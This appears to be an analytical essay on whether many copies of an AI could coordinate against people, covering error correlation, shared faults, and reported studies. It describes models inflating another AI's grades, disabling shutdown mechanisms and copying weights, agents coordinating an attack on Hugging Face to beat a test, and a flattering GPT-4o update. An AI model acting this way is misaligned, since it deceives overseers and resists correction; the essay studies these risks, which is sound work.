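An AI that had to deceive people for months would also need to avoid careless mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, and those in each group differed only in details such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues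 also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

Small error rates add up in a long plan. A model that gets each step right 97.8% of the time, as Astra did on single tries, would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 11% of the time if its mistakes were independent. That error rate might be enough to expose a plot that any single mistake would ruin. But many mistakes are harmless, and an agent can often notice and correct its mistakes. The test also gave the models no tools.

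People make careless mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues gave the first question in each group to four people, who answered 90.8% correctly, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person on a single try. The selection of questions also favoured people, because the researchers kept only those that some earlier model had got wrong and at least three of the four people had got right. They did not test whether people could be right 16 times in a row. A person with 90.8% accuracy and independent mistakes would do so about a fifth of the time. The 86% figure therefore shows that models are less dependable than one would expect from their headline scores, but it is not evidence that people are more dependable than models.

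### Shared faults

Whether a million copies of an AI are more dangerous than one depends partly on how alike they are. Suppose a company uses a million copies of a model to check invoices. If they all overlook the same fake supplier, they have a *shared fault*. If each copy notices the fraud but independently decides to keep quiet, they have made *similar choices*. If they exchange messages and agree to hide the fraud, that is *deliberate coordination*. Shared faults make copies poor at checking one another, and similar choices could lead to large-scale betrayal without any plot. Only deliberate coordination would let them adjust a joint plan when people resisted.

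Copies of an AI model can be expected to share faults because they run from the same file. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison posted a quotation responding to users who thought Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. According to the quotation, tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same model file, which did not change.

The results of *Humanity's First Exam* indicate how often copies of a model fail together. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each model, so each run was in effect a separate copy. From these runs, they estimated how often four copies would all be right and how often at least one would be. The rest of the table is calculated from these estimates.

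| Model | All four copies right | All four wrong | Some right, some wrong | All four right if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 93.8% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 16.4% | 31.0% | 22.3% |

When at least one of four copies of Astra was wrong, all four were wrong about 84% of the time. Asking three more copies to check the first one's answer would therefore have caught few of its mistakes. Copies of Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, differed much more often. A few faulty questions may have exaggerated the agreement, though an AI judge rated only about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly defensible.

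Small changes to a question made a larger difference. A model that failed one question in a group was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. A company that wants copies to check one another's work should therefore probably give them the same invoice in different forms.

Models from different companies also make the same mistakes. In the groups of questions that at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a question at random. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question about positions in space, although the 18 models together made only 11 mistakes in 324 attempts at the other three questions.

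The 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found even closer agreement on multiple-choice questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the models had made independent mistakes, their majority would have been right about 95% of the time even if each had been right only 70% of the time. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

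Forecasts allow a rough comparison between AI models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the answers to 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but leaving out the suspect questions hardly changed the result. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the effective-number formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research, and because an event that surprises everyone will make the errors of any group look alike.

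*CogGym* (2026), which compares AI models with people in published psychology experiments, gives a similar reason for caution. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments, and the study attributes this largely to the experiments themselves. Some questions are hard for everyone, but in *Humanity's First Exam* people and models struggled with different kinds of question. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. A person checking an AI's work may therefore catch mistakes that another AI would miss.

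Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards and on a set of résumés, and found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them. If this pattern continues, buying AI from several developers will protect an army less as the systems improve.

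A shared fault can also reach a huge number of people at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage bad ideas. The company restored an earlier version within days. In this respect AI is easier to contain than people are, since nobody could have reversed the same change in a million human advisers in a week. But OpenAI could act quickly because users noticed the flattery and the company controlled the computers running the model. It could not have corrected a fault that stayed hidden, or one in stolen copies.

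### Similar choices

Two copies can make the same mistake but have different goals, so tests of knowledge reveal little about their choices. Questions about values reveal more. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with people on pairs of questions that meant the same thing in different words. People gave matching answers about 85% of the time, a model called Scout about 90%, and the other eight models every time. This consistency may make it harder for a plotter to change an AI's answer by rewording a request, though none of these questions was designed to trick the models.

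Other changes to a question had more effect. When the researchers reversed the order of the answers to a question about interest in politics, the share of people choosing the first category fell by about 4 percentage points. The share hardly changed for three of the models, but it fell by about 11 points for a model from the French company Mistral.

Making the same choice can be a disadvantage. In the minority game, an odd number of players each choose one of two options, and those who pick the less popular one win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) had 11 agents play it, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage, which disappeared when there were two or three. Six Pro agents did worse than the five weaker agents. Giving each agent its own source of randomness did not restore the advantage.

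Arithmetic explains why copies do badly in this game. If everyone else chooses at random, a single player wins about 38% of the time. Three players who always choose alike win only about 14% of the time, because at most two of the other eight can join them without making a majority. Six who always choose alike are a majority of the 11, so they lose every time. The experiment was small, with one pair of models and one to three repetitions of each set-up, but its results fit this explanation.

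Acting alike helps in games that reward players for making the same choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Two copies that were certain to choose alike would either both cooperate or both betray each other, so a copy that knew this would have a reason to cooperate. Copies might even start a revolt at the same moment without exchanging a message. But a takeover would also require them to do different jobs, and judging by the minority game, they may find it hard to divide those jobs without communicating.

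Copies may not always choose alike, because companies usually run models with some randomness, and an average doesn't always show how alike they are. Suppose a company tests a model on 25 tasks, runs each task equally often, and finds that the model cheats in 64% of runs. Its copies could still be perfectly alike, cheating in every run of 16 tasks and in none of the other nine. A rate of 1% would mean that some copies cheated at a task that other copies did honestly, because cheating in every run of even one task would give a rate of at least 4%.

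If copies varied like this, some might agree to help a plotter while others refused, so neither the plotter nor the public could count on all of them. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of agreeing to a forbidden task, and each answer is independent. Someone who asked 500 times would have about a 99% chance of getting at least one copy to agree.

### Deliberate coordination

The Navier–Stokes agents coordinated on a large scale, but OpenAI had told them to. The danger would be greater if AIs helped one another against instructions. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models would protect another AI from being shut down. In most of the scenarios, a model was asked to grade another AI's work at a fictional company, where an honest grade would lead to that AI's shutdown. In others, the model managed files that included the other AI's weights,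 the numbers produced by training. The instructions never told the model to protect anyone, but it could find out how well it and the other AI had worked together before.

All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other AI. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to carry out the task and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal.

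The researchers varied the relationship between the AIs as a control. Models protected even an AI they had worked with badly, but they did so more often when the past cooperation had been good. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another AI and in 1% when it did not. Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier experiments resisted shutdown mostly when the instructions stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Dawn Song, who led the new research, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language.

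*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, added a control that kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, it found no significant difference between the protection given to people and to AIs. The original results may therefore reflect an unwillingness to harm any colleague. A model that breaks rules to save a colleague is still a poor supervisor, but loyalty to colleagues in general is a much weaker basis for an alliance of AIs against people than loyalty to AIs in particular.

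The rates also vary a good deal. The replication confirmed the general pattern in five models, and its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. Its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, and Potter's team also got different results when it repeated its own test of that model. The larger of the five Qwen3.5 models generally protected others less, though not at every step up in size. In both studies only one AI made decisions, and the other could not help, reply or return the favour. The studies therefore tested whether an AI would break rules for another, but not whether the two could carry out a plan together.

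METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff from two AI safety organisations, describes how many of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board in 2026 to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found one another on the board while looking for ways to beat a test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually joined the attack.

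The agents could talk to each other, so they solved the problem that the copies in the minority game could not. The agent that created the board was running out of computing time, so it handed its work to a new agent with more time, which then assigned jobs to the rest. A human plotter who approached 1,200 strangers would run a high risk that one would go to the police. These agents recruited more than half of those on the board, and the attack still went ahead. But around 500 did not join, so even here the agents did not all act together.

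Some of the agents gave up their own chances of passing the test to help the others. Agents that cared only about their own scores would have had little reason to do this, so it is evidence that agents can act as allies without being asked. But they may have given up less than it seems. Axios reports that the group chose agents that were close to the end of their runs or had already seen forbidden answers. One of them reasoned that its own chances were probably close to zero anyway.
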